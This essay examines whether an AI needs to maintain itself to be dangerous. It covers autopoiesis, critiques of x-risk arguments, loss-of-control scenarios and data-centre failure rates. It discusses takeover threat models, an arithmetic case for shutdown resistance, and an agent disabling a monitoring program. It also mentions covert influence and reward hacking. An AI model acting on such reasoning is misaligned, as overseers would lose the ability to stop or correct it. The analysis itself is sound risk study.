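# Does Dangerous AI Need to Maintain Itself, or Can It Depend on Human-Run Infrastructure?

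## The argument that an AI must sustain itself to be dangerous

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much safety this dependence provides. Some argue that a program that turns against people cannot do much harm, because people can shut it down. Others reply that it can do great harm before anyone shuts it down, or while the people in charge of it have their own reasons to keep it running.

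The claim that people could unplug a dangerous AI rests on a more general argument from biology. Organisms find their own energy, repair their own tissues and reproduce. AI systems do none of these things, and some writers conclude that they pose no serious threat to humanity until they can.

### What an AI system consists of

Anyone who uses a chatbot is using a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until they turn an input into a useful output. The file does nothing until a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which repeatedly combine them with the input to produce an answer piece by piece. Large models need many chips working together in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network connections, and whose staff replace parts when they fail. Companies rent out processing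 hardware and time on it, known as compute, by the hour. Data centres depend in turn on power stations, chip factories and mines, each with its own workforce.

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough compute can run it. Some developers keep their weights secret, but others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run even if the developer later objects.

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface. An agent can also make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent with a payment card can rent a server, while a chatbot that only answers questions affects the world through its readers.

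Cutting power to an AI model stops its computation but leaves its saved weights intact. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a metaphysics paper, contrasts this with death, since hardware without power only stops executing instructions, while an organism whose metabolism stops begins to decay at once. The model can run again later from the same weights, even on another continent, so stopping it permanently requires finding every copy.

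Self-maintenance, self-replication and self-sufficiency are easy to confuse. A system maintains itself if it keeps itself running, which includes getting energy and repairing or replacing its parts. In AI research, self-replication means that a system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, but not that it makes the machine. Self-sufficiency is far more demanding. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with the machinery they run on, that could keep going and multiplying if every human died. An agent that copied its weights to a rented server would have replicated without becoming any more self-sufficient, because the server would still depend on human technicians to replace its disks.

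### Fix's argument from bodies

*No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Fix, 2023) is one of the bluntest statements of the biological argument. Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, was responding to several open letters about AI, some of which ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk.

The argument starts from evolution, which on Fix's account rewards competence, the ability to survive and reproduce, rather than intelligence. Organisms mostly have this ability without understanding it. Bacteria live in extreme environments without knowing any biochemistry, and human cells likewise digest food and copy themselves without the conscious mind knowing how. Language and logic, which AI systems now imitate well, are a small addition to this competence.

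Fix then argues that minds cannot exist without bodies, and proposes asking what an AI eats for breakfast. A person's breakfast depends on a supply chain and then on a metabolism that took billions of years to evolve. People designed the AI's metabolism and have to supply its energy. If they stopped powering and repairing the servers behind ChatGPT, Fix says the intelligence would last "a few seconds at best".

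Fix thinks it would be immensely difficult for engineers to build a body that looks after itself, because matter can break down in countless ways but become self-sustaining in very few. Nobody has made robots that repair their own circuits or forage for energy. Fix would bet that the only workable route is to start with an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years, and that even then extinction is the likelier result. Fix concludes that without a body that both sustains and replicates itself, the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero", and the worst case is a rogue bot that people unplug. In a footnote, Fix argues that an AI that spreads like a computer virus would have to commandeer data centres, which people could still switch off, and that big organisms with big appetites, such as whales, are easy to kill.

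The claim that minds need bodies is true of AI in a weak sense, because a model's weights need chips to run on. The argument depends on the further requirement that the body sustain itself. Fix also uses "self-replicating" in the biological sense of a body that builds another body, so an agent that copies its weights to a new server does not meet the condition.

The premise about difficulty is weaker than it looks. Evolution is the only process known to have produced self-sustaining bodies, but that is only the record so far, and Fix allows that machines might learn to sustain themselves. An industrial economy already keeps an enormous stock of machines running, although hardly any of them repairs itself, because other parts of the economy, which at present include people, do the repairs. Whether machines could replace those people is a question about robots and factories, and the billion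 years that Fix allots to an artificial cell have little bearing on it. The "few seconds" figure also conflates losing power with losing repairs. A data centre stops almost at once without power, but how long it could run without repairs is an engineering question.

The larger gap is in the step just before the conclusion. "Precisely zero" follows only if nothing can bring humanity down while depending on it, and Fix offers little support for that beyond the point that AI can be unplugged. One of the essay's own examples of competence is the virus, which takes over its host's replication machinery. Viruses kill people even though they cannot reproduce without a host.

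### The Noema version

Three researchers at Montreal universities and one at Google made a milder case in the magazine Noema the same year. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but not impossible, and argue only that it should not be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. For the sake of argument, they assume a superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task.

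When one species wipes out another, they write, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the environment. None of these fits AI as it stands. People supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, and without that supply the systems cannot maintain themselves. An AI could regard people as superfluous only after full automation of a long list of activities:

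- mining, shipping and the trade in precious metals
- the building and upkeep of power plants
- chip factories and data centre construction
- the laying of internet cables, and all the logistics in between

Until automation is complete, a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people, as people need plants for oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. People could also intervene at each step towards full automation. Richards and colleagues expect these steps to come slowly because robotics lags behind software.

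This is more careful than Fix's argument because it specifies what would have to change. However, the oxygen comparison supports a weaker conclusion than intended. People depend on plants and so keep a great many alive, but they do so on their own terms, cutting down forests and planting wheat. An AI that depended on people in this way would have a reason to keep enough workers at the power stations, but no reason to leave them in charge.

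Richards and colleagues do consider an AI that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons on its behalf. They propose teaching the public about AI and building defences against manipulation, much as companies now train staff to spot phishing emails. These precautions are sensible, but they give no reason to think an AI couldn't manipulate people in this way.

### Two claims inside one argument

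The argument that an AI must sustain itself to be dangerous contains two claims that writers often conflate, though either could be true without the other. The first, about motive, is that a system that does not maintain itself has no goals of its own. The second, about power, is that such a system cannot survive a conflict with people.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* is a recent source for the first. An organism must work constantly to stay in existence, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production, and the drive to keep going is part of its physical make-up. A data centre consumes vast energy, but the model is a logical pattern imposed on silicon, and the silicon has no drive to preserve it. The paper bases this contrast on an idealist metaphysics in which metabolism is the outward appearance of a conscious subject. A reader can reject that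 metaphysics and still find the contrast useful.

Even if the claim about motive is right and an AI would never start a fight on its own account, it might still do terrible harm by carrying out a task that somebody had set it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI might contribute to catastrophe, argues that none of this requires consciousness or hostility. Badly specified objectives, human misuse and an institution's unsafe incentives can all produce dangerous behaviour.

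The claim about power is that people would win against an AI whatever its goals. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a similar "oversight" story, in which humanity survives powerful and ill-disposed AI systems because it can reliably detect and disable them. Pulling the plug would disable such a system, if people can reach it, but wouldn't help them detect it. Sienicki and Sienicki add an obstacle that arises between detecting a system and disabling it. An organisation that has come to rely on an AI for logistics or medicine may keep every legal right to switch it off but have no workable way of managing without it.

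An AI would also need more from people than electricity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American, who can get drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from access to a society. If an AI gets its power the same way, that power depends on people employing it, paying it and listening to it, which they may refuse to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from this dependence. It argues that an AI that still needed human labour could covertly influence leaders and public opinion, pay individuals or companies to do things for it, or hack critical infrastructure. The disagreement is about whether people could in practice withhold what the AI needs from them, and general arguments about bodies and minds cannot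 settle it.

The two claims are also hard to reconcile. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to protect people because it would recognise that it needs them. This assumes the AI cares about its continued existence, which the claim about motive denies. An AI that does not care about its own survival has no such reason to spare the technicians, provided it can finish its task before the power fails.

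### What "dangerous" can mean

How much self-maintenance matters depends on the harm in question. The ladder below runs from the least harm to the greatest.

| Outcome | What happens | The question about upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | A company, a service or a limited group of people suffers harm and recovers | Does it matter who keeps the machine running, if the harm comes first? |
| Mass-casualty harm | Very many people die, and human society continues | How long would the AI have to stay in operation, and would anyone be trying to stop it? |
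| Lasting loss of control | AI systems go on operating and people have no clear way to stop them | Can an AI keep getting power, chips and repairs from a society that wants it gone? |
| Takeover | AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's will | Can a system that lives off human labour command that labour? |
| Extinction that the AI outlives | Every human dies and the machines carry on | Could machines do all the upkeep themselves? |

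Loss of control and takeover are different things. A program that nobody can eradicate is out of control even if it rules no one.

Researchers have not agreed on what loss of control means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing definitions and found that only some make it irreversible. It then plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm). The mildest category, "deviation", covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be.

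The two axes help with this dispute because an AI's dependence on people mostly affects persistence. A system that people can switch off may still cause very severe harm before they do so. Persistence also does not depend only on the AI's ability to keep running. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that in a vulnerable enough system, one action could start a cascade of failures that continues with no AI active.

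Killing everyone is much harder than killing millions. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), an article for Scientific American, describes how three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to work out how an AI might do it. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if it used all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of its victims would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The researchers thought a combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone infected, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

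The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the capacity to keep operating without human support. The last is self-sufficiency or something close to it, and Vermeer argues that it is necessary because the AI would have to take further action to deal with survivors of a collapse. This reasoning applies better to pathogens than to greenhouse gases, which persist for hundreds or thousands of years even if the machines that released them stop running. An AI may therefore not need full self-sufficiency to cause an extinction that it does not outlive.

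Fix says that any tool that augments human abilities is dangerous, and Richards and colleagues accept that a flawed AI inside an autonomous nuclear strike system could help to kill millions. They dispute the "existential" risk, a term that does not always mean extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also apply it to a future in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices, though not to one in which AI merely holds political control. Sienicki and Sienicki include permanent disempowerment even if people survive and prosper. In such futures, the technicians would still be alive and working. Fix's claim of "precisely zero" risk has to cover these futures too, and the breakfast question cannot rule them out unless people would always be able to withdraw the work that AI depends on.

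The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND work, argues that people who lost control to an AI would probably never regain it. The AI could therefore take over while it still depended on people and would have time to build replacements for them afterwards. The checkpoints in the Noema essay assume the reverse order, with people still able to call a halt while the mines and chip factories are being automated.

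## Whether having goals requires being alive

The idea that only a self-maintaining system can have goals of its own is older than the argument about AI risk. Biologists and philosophers developed it to explain how organisms differ from machines, starting with the living cell.

### How a cell makes itself

In the 1960s, medical students kept asking their teacher, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, what all living things have in common. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines a living thing by how its parts produce one another. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes components, which keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

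In a cell, metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules. Some of these form a membrane, which lets nutrients in and keeps the catalysts that drive the reactions close together, so the reactions continue. The reactions also produce the material that repairs the membrane, so if either metabolism or the membrane fails for long, the other fails too.

*Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) describes a 1974 computer simulation that reduces this loop to a few rules. Raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which join into chains and eventually decay. Raw material passes easily through a chain, but links hardly ever do and catalysts never do. Chains sometimes close into a ring, and when part of the ring decays, links trapped inside tend to close the gap.

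A car also consists of linked processes, but driving it doesn't make any car parts. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic, meaning that the machines produce something other than themselves. A data centre is allopoietic too, since the computation that answers a user's question doesn't make chips or repair cooling pumps.

Autopoiesis does not require reproduction, which Varela treats as a later complication, so a sterile mule is as autopoietic as a horse. Fix's requirement that a body both sustain and replicate itself is stricter. Autopoiesis also doesn't require independence. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, point out that plants need sunlight but do nothing to sustain the sun. Cells in a laboratory dish are fully autopoietic, yet they die if nobody renews the liquid they feed on.

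### From self-production to goals

Maturana and Varela, who founded the theory, did not think it implied that organisms have goals. They called living systems "purposeless" because they held that purpose is something an observer adds when describing a machine, living or not, in a wider setting.

Varela at first denied that organisms have purposes, but later changed his view. A chemist can describe a bacterium swimming towards sugar entirely in terms of molecules and fluid flow, but the sugar is food only because the bacterium uses it to keep itself going. Varela writes that living things have a "permanent lack", meaning that any breakdown, from a shortage of one chemical to a tear in the organism's boundary, sets off an action that supplies what is missing. In 1997 he still denied that this implied any purpose. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) proposed revising the view, customary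 since Kant, that observers read purposes into organisms. It treats purpose as a real biological feature, connected to the process by which an organism establishes its identity.

Varela's successors in the enactive school, who hold that cognition depends on the living body, think a self-supporting loop is not enough for a system to have goals. In some simple computer models, each cell of a grid stays at rest because its neighbours do. The cells form a closed network, but nothing is at stake in it. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add a condition they call precariousness. A process in the network is precarious if it would stop or run down without the network's support, even if it still got help from outside.

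They also describe how an investigator could look for such a network by intervening on one process at a time and noting which others stop. Unplugging an air conditioner ends temperature regulation, whereas changing the thermostat setting only alters the room's temperature. Only the first kind of dependence counts. If the processes depend on one another in a loop, and each would run down without the loop, the system is autonomous.

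Precariousness is supposed to give a system goals because every part of a precarious system tends to decay. The system has to keep acting to delay that decay, so events can go better or worse for it by a standard that no designer supplied. *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017) centres the argument on death, arguing that life matters to an individual that must constantly create the conditions of its own existence.

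Montévil and Mossio (2015) define the loop more exactly and call it closure of constraints. They separate the matter and energy flowing through an organism from the structures that channel the flow. A structure acts as a constraint if it shapes a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. Over longer periods, enzymes wear out and have to be rebuilt. Closure exists when each constraint depends on others for its upkeep and helps maintain others. A candle flame lacks closure because, although it keeps itself burning, it does not build the wick.

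Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that closure gives purpose a naturalistic basis. In a system with closure, the constraints collectively maintain the organisation that maintains them. The system therefore determines itself, and the goal of its activity is to keep itself going. They might extend this account to a symbiosis or an ecosystem, but they consider closure outside biology highly unlikely.

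Not everyone who studies living systems accepts this. In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) ask whether organisms differ so radically from the rest of nature that scientists need the language of purpose to explain them. *A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts research centred on organisms but warns that it can become "descriptive vitalism" unless it explains how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter.

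Even if the enactive account is right, it explains only how something can be good or bad *for* a system, which is one meaning of having a goal. People also say a system has a goal when it reliably works towards a result and corrects its course when something gets in the way. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this weaker sense, and it is dangerous to the pilot it is following even though nothing is good or bad for the missile.

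### Jaeger and Harvey on machines without motives

Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses the theory of autopoiesis to argue that AI systems are not agents. An organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and it has this goal because of how it is organised. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and target from people. It may choose among tasks without supervision, but it always does so on somebody's behalf. On Jaeger's account, even a large language model completes text because its developers gave it that task.

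Jaeger adds that an algorithm, unlike an organism, uses no energy to keep itself in existence. Computers also separate software from hardware, so one machine can run any program. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the genes specify the enzymes that read them. To become an agent in this sense, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, and nobody knows how to build such a system.

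One objection is that a program could imitate autopoiesis. Jaeger grants that researchers have created self-producing patterns in software, including in programs that rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger argues that such a simulation must leave out part of what an organism can do, and that current AI does not attempt one. Jaeger concludes that an unaligned general AI "running free" is extremely unlikely, and that people should worry about deceptive and harmful uses of narrow AI.

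The paper predicts that algorithms will be unable to do certain things, such as cope with ambiguity or use common sense, and these predictions have held up poorly. AI agents now take loosely worded assignments, work out the steps and change course when one fails. The paper's claim about where their goals come from does not depend on these predictions, so it could still be true.

Jaeger also argues that an algorithm can affect the physical world only by influencing its users or by driving hardware that people have attached to it. Jaeger intends this to show how confined algorithms are, but the users of AI include ministers and engineers, and the hardware includes factory robots and weapons.

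Inman Harvey's *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from artificial life, a field that tries to understand living systems by building imitations of them. Harvey divides AI research into a computational tradition and a cybernetic one inspired by living things. The cybernetic tradition made deep learning possible, but researchers still follow the computational tradition in seeing their work as making tools for people to use. Harvey argues that such tools have no motivations of their own, so human users alone are to blame for the risk of robots taking over, because "the robots could not care less". The paper's subtitle pairs mortality with existential risk, and on the enactive view the two are connected because a machine that cannot die has nothing at stake.

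Harvey may well be right about blame, but we can't infer much about risk from that. When a neglected dam bursts, its owners are at fault and the water has no motives, but people downstream still need to know how likely the dam is to burst.

A machine's indifference may make it more dangerous. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) accepts that simulated agents lack true motivation and argues that this lack predicts faults such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), co-written by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, observes that artificial agents struggle to provide "aligned care" while mortal organisms care for each other with relative ease. If that is right, a machine that does not care about its own survival may not care about the survival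 of others either.

### Hossaini's reversal

Ali Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that a machine with an organism's kind of agency is a nearer and more plausible threat than a superintelligence. Current AI systems pursue goals that people assign, and intelligence alone does not motivate anything. But evolution produced capable agents such as bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced much intelligence. A machine with this kind of agency would capture energy, maintain itself and reproduce, and with hardly any thought it could become invasive like zebra mussels.

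There is little evidence that this threat is near. Hossaini cites a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles with a simple neural network, and computer models of how bees count and how slime moulds solve a mathematical problem. These show that simple systems can behave in complicated ways, but none of them built a replacement for itself, and Hossaini's warning about the robot is conditional. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the threat could come from deliberate development, because some researchers regard the lack of life-like autonomy as a gap to fill. *OpenLife* (2026), which works towards artificial life made of language-model agents, takes life-like autonomy to mean that an agent acts to contribute to its own continued existence.

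Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and audits of energy use across digital networks to detect emerging agency. The audits might detect a program that was secretly using other people's machines. The standards seem misdirected, because they would ban a solar-powered weather station but not an agent that paid for electricity from the grid.

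*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025), a reply in the same journal issue, argues that only cells have even minimal agency. Soto and Sonnenschein write that an AI system cannot maintain or reproduce itself or make its own hardware, and that any agency it seems to have belongs to the people who created it. They see the pressing problem as harm "totally attributable to human agency".

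These biologists and Hossaini agree that present-day AI has no goals of its own. That alone does not make it harmless. Soto and Sonnenschein also deny that viruses have agency, yet viruses cause harm. The argument that AI will not take over must also assume that a machine without goals of its own would never resist people or seize control from them.

### Why an indifferent machine might resist being stopped

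Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, because it would win more games that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Whatever an agent is trying to bring about in the future, it is usually more likely to succeed if it is still there to act.

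A little arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of completing its task if it keeps running, while the task has a probability *q* of getting done if people stop the agent now. Resisting carries a cost *c*, the amount by which it lowers the chance of success, for instance because people notice and intervene. An agent that chooses its actions only by the chance of completion will resist whenever

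*p* − *c* > *q*.

If *p* is 90 percent, *q* is 10 percent and *c* is 30 percent, resisting gives the agent a 60 percent chance of success, compared with 10 percent for complying. The inequality has no term for the value of staying alive, so it can hold even for an agent that fears nothing and for which nothing is good or bad.

By the same inequality, an agent sometimes has no reason to resist shutdown. If another copy will take over the job at once, *q* is as high as *p* and the agent gains nothing by resisting. Unlike an organism, which cannot hand over its life to a replacement, the agent has reason to protect its own hardware only as a means of keeping the task going. Resistance also makes no sense if the task will be finished in a few seconds, or if people will almost certainly detect the resistance. An agent that cannot represent its own shutdown, or does not plan that far ahead, will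 not make the calculation at all. Developers can also try to make obedience to a stop command part of the objective. Whether they can do so reliably depends on training, not on whether the agent has a metabolism.

Instrumental convergence is a tendency that arises under certain conditions, most likely in capable agents on long assignments. It does not prove that every AI will resist being shut down, but it does undermine the inference that an AI with no drive to survive will not resist.

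Having a task to complete also gives the superintelligence in the Noema essay a reason to protect the technicians it needs, even if it does not value its own existence. That reason lasts only until the task is complete or something else can do the technicians' jobs.

### Whether the source of a goal changes the damage

A biologist who agrees with Jaeger could accept all of this and answer that the task still came from outside the system. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) holds that an AI system's ends are extrinsic, like those of a bed. An oak tree grows and feeds itself by its own nature, while a bed is for sleeping in only because people made it and use it for that. The paper's subtitle still calls instrumental goals structural features to be managed, and the paper does not conclude that they are unreal.

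Unlike a bed, an agent works out for itself how to achieve the end its user gives it, and its methods may include things the user never considered and would have forbidden. If it disables a monitoring program because the program keeps interrupting its work, the user imposed the job but not that step.

Sometimes nobody exactly chose the goal either. Jaeger concedes that developers specify the objectives of language models in a "very implicit and indirect manner", through large datasets and broad training methods. They choose a training procedure, then have to test the resulting model to find out what it tends to do. It is fair to say that this tendency was "imposed from outside", but it need not match what anyone intended.

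Where a goal comes from matters for some purposes, such as helping a court decide whom to hold responsible. It also suggests a remedy, because whoever set a task may be able to withdraw it, which no one can do with a bacterium's drive to feed. But the remedy works only if that person can still reach the system and the system accepts the change. An agent has the same instrumental reason to avoid a new task as to avoid being switched off, since either could keep it from finishing its current task.

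The damage something can do does not depend on where its purpose comes from. A landmine gets its purpose entirely from the soldiers who bury it, but it can still kill a farmer decades after the war, when nobody is left who wants it to explode.

### Schwitzgebel's robot

The argument so far has granted that AI systems are not autopoietic. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, doubts that this must remain true. His example of a minimally autopoietic AI system is a reply to people such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who question whether AI could be conscious partly because it does not produce itself. The example is equally useful for judging how demanding a test of agency autopoiesis is.

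Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge runs low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, scans the part to check that it is compatible, releases the damaged piece and installs the replacement. It can also eject a faulty processor and run on two others until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces broken sections. If the robot had to defend itself against intruders, someone could send it harmful parts with false labels, and it would learn to reject them. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building all this with ordinary AI and engineering tools.

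One natural objection is that the robot buys its parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. The robot could also assemble a leg from three pieces. Another objection is that cells renew themselves continuously. Schwitzgebel answers that periodic replacement should count, and that one could put the robot in an acidic environment where its shell needed constant recoating. Maturana and Varela themselves say that a machine's organisation does not depend on what its components are made of.

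The vitamin reply is weaker than it looks, because a person takes in only a few molecules ready-made and builds nearly everything else from simpler materials, while the robot takes in a finished leg, or three large pieces of one. Maturana and Varela deny that a car is autopoietic because independent processes make its components, and an independent factory likewise makes the robot's parts. The test of precariousness also gives a mixed result. The robot's overall shape would collapse without power, as Di Paolo and Thompson require, but a spare leg could stay intact in a warehouse for years without the robot's help.

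Whether the robot counts as autopoietic hardly matters to the question of danger. If it does, ordinary engineering can achieve autopoiesis, and a system can have it while posing very little threat. The robot would still depend on others to make, deliver and pay for its parts. If it does not count because an autopoietic system must make its own components, then the standard requires something close to a self-contained industry and excludes many systems that could hurt people. A military drone that flies for six hours and never repairs itself is dangerous, but it would fail either version of the standard.

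Schwitzgebel also suggests that a group of robots could count as a single autopoietic system, recruiting and ejecting members as needed. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups of people, and people combined with devices, can be autonomous agents without being alive as wholes, because their living members provide the self-maintenance. Such a system must be a distinct individual, originate its own activity and regulate that activity by norms. Whether a particular company meets these conditions is open to dispute, but a company that runs an AI does maintain itself by paying for electricity, hiring technicians and replacing failed disks. The model on its servers does no repairs, but it can keep running as long as the company does them.

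## What people do to keep AI running

A company that runs an AI depends on many workers at other firms to balance the electricity grid, deliver diesel, repair cables and make chips. If they all stopped working at once, some parts of the system would fail within hours and others would last for years.

### Electricity and fuel

Power stations must generate as much electricity as customers are using at every moment, and control room operators do part of this balancing. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how demand soared during the February 2021 winter storm in Texas while the cold disrupted power plants, and operators had to disconnect customers to bring demand down to the available supply. Other workers maintain the lines. Devices called reclosers restore power automatically after a brief fault, but as Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017)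 explains, technicians have to clear any lasting damage before somebody closes the breaker by hand.

No one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, and there are few detailed estimates. Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-plant control rooms, wrote one of them in answer to a reader's question on the question-and-answer site The Straight Dope. *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* estimates how long power plants in the United States and Canada would keep running if their staff suddenly disappeared.

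| Type of plant | What would stop it | Likely running time |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Nobody answers the critical alarms, which come every one to three hours, or bulldozes coal onto the conveyor | 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas | The pipeline loses pressure | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | An event that requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment fails | Days or weeks |

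The grid would fail sooner than its best plants because a failure in one place overloads others. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to contain the damage. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin 4 to 6 hours after people vanished, that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, and that only a few abandoned sites would still have power after a week.

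This is one engineer's guess from about two decades ago. Since then, coal's share of American electricity has fallen from half to far less, and wind and solar have grown a great deal, so the grid might last somewhat longer today. But gas has replaced much of the coal, and gas plants would have only a few days of pipeline pressure.

Data centres keep diesel generators for when the grid fails. The fuel stored on site can last up to 96 hours, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, while Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* gives 48 hours as typical. Enchanted Rock sells rival gas generators, so it has an interest in making diesel look bad, but its arithmetic is easy to check. A 500-megawatt site burns 873,600 gallons a day, and a tanker carries about 8,000, so refilling a two-day supply takes 219 deliveries. A grid failure can also disrupt the diesel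 supply, as Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) note in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report from the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability. They add that some large AI sites were built quickly on designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining, with relatively little protection against failures.

Most of the generators would still be working when their fuel ran out. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend assuming that a well-maintained diesel generator runs for 1,100 hours on average before it fails. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that a generator is still running after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/1,100), or 92 percent after 96 hours and 74 percent after two weeks. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* gives a slightly higher two-week figure of 80 percent.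 One Amazon data centre in Virginia has 93 generators. At the 1,100-hour average, about eight would fail in the first four days, and the rest would then run out of diesel.

Solar panels need no fuel deliveries. Marqusee and Stringer estimate that a solar installation runs for an average of 13,500 hours before it fails completely if all its power passes through one central inverter, the device that converts the power for ordinary use. With several inverters, the average rises to 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. Both estimates assume good maintenance. pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023) reports that solar panels with enough storage have a better than 95 percent chance of lasting through a two-week outage at a military site. A large AI data centre would need a very large field of panels to do the same.

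### Cooling and networks

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Even a brief interruption in cooling can force AI hardware to slow down or shut off, as Robb (2026) reports in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*. The pumps and fans also need electricity, so cooling stops when the power does, and it may fail earlier if a pump breaks and nobody repairs it.

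Inside a data centre, cables and switches join the chips into one machine. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. That is about 0.7 percent a year, but large clusters have so many links that failures are frequent. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 chips in which each link lasts five years on average. Some link in that cluster would fail roughly every 26 minutes.

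Cables outside the building are harder to protect. Donnellan and colleagues found that damage to fibre-optic cables was the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025. Ships, thieves, saboteurs and bad weather can all cut a cable, and a crew then has to repair it. A model can keep computing without an outside connection, but an agent needs one to send messages or control equipment elsewhere. According to *The consequences of large scale blackouts*, telecommunications also stop entirely without electricity, so in a general blackout an AI with four days of diesel might still have almost nothing to connect to.

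### How quickly the hardware would wear out

A data centre with power and cooling would still lose machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training a large language model, gives figures for 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Over 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the training. The rows of the breakdown that concern GPUs and their memory add up to 268, so the number of faults per GPU per year is

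*f* = (268 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.11.

Newer figures from Meta are better. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs. It suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and GPUs or their memory accounted for 214 of the 678 interruptions listed. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the yearly rate is

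*f* = (2.3 ÷ 1,000) × 365 × (214 ÷ 678) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.033.

This excludes faults in devices on the server's internal connections, because only some of those devices were GPUs. Counting all of those faults would raise the rate to about 0.05. Faults in GPU computation became rarer partly because engineers had addressed specific causes of failure and removed malfunctioning chips from service.

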